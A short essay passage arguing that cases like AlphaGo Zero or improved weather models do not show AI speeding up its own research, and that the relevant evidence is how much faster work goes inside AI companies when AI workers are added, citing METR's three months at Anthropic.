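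None of the fields contains a case of the feedback that Patel and Erdil are arguing about. AlphaGo did not design AlphaGo Zero, and a better weather model does not make the next one easier to build. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, but that made it better at Go and did not speed up DeepMind's research. Counting more fields will not help, because the relevant evidence is how much faster research goes inside the companies when they add AI workers without adding chips. METR's three months at Anthropic are an early attempt to collect that evidence.
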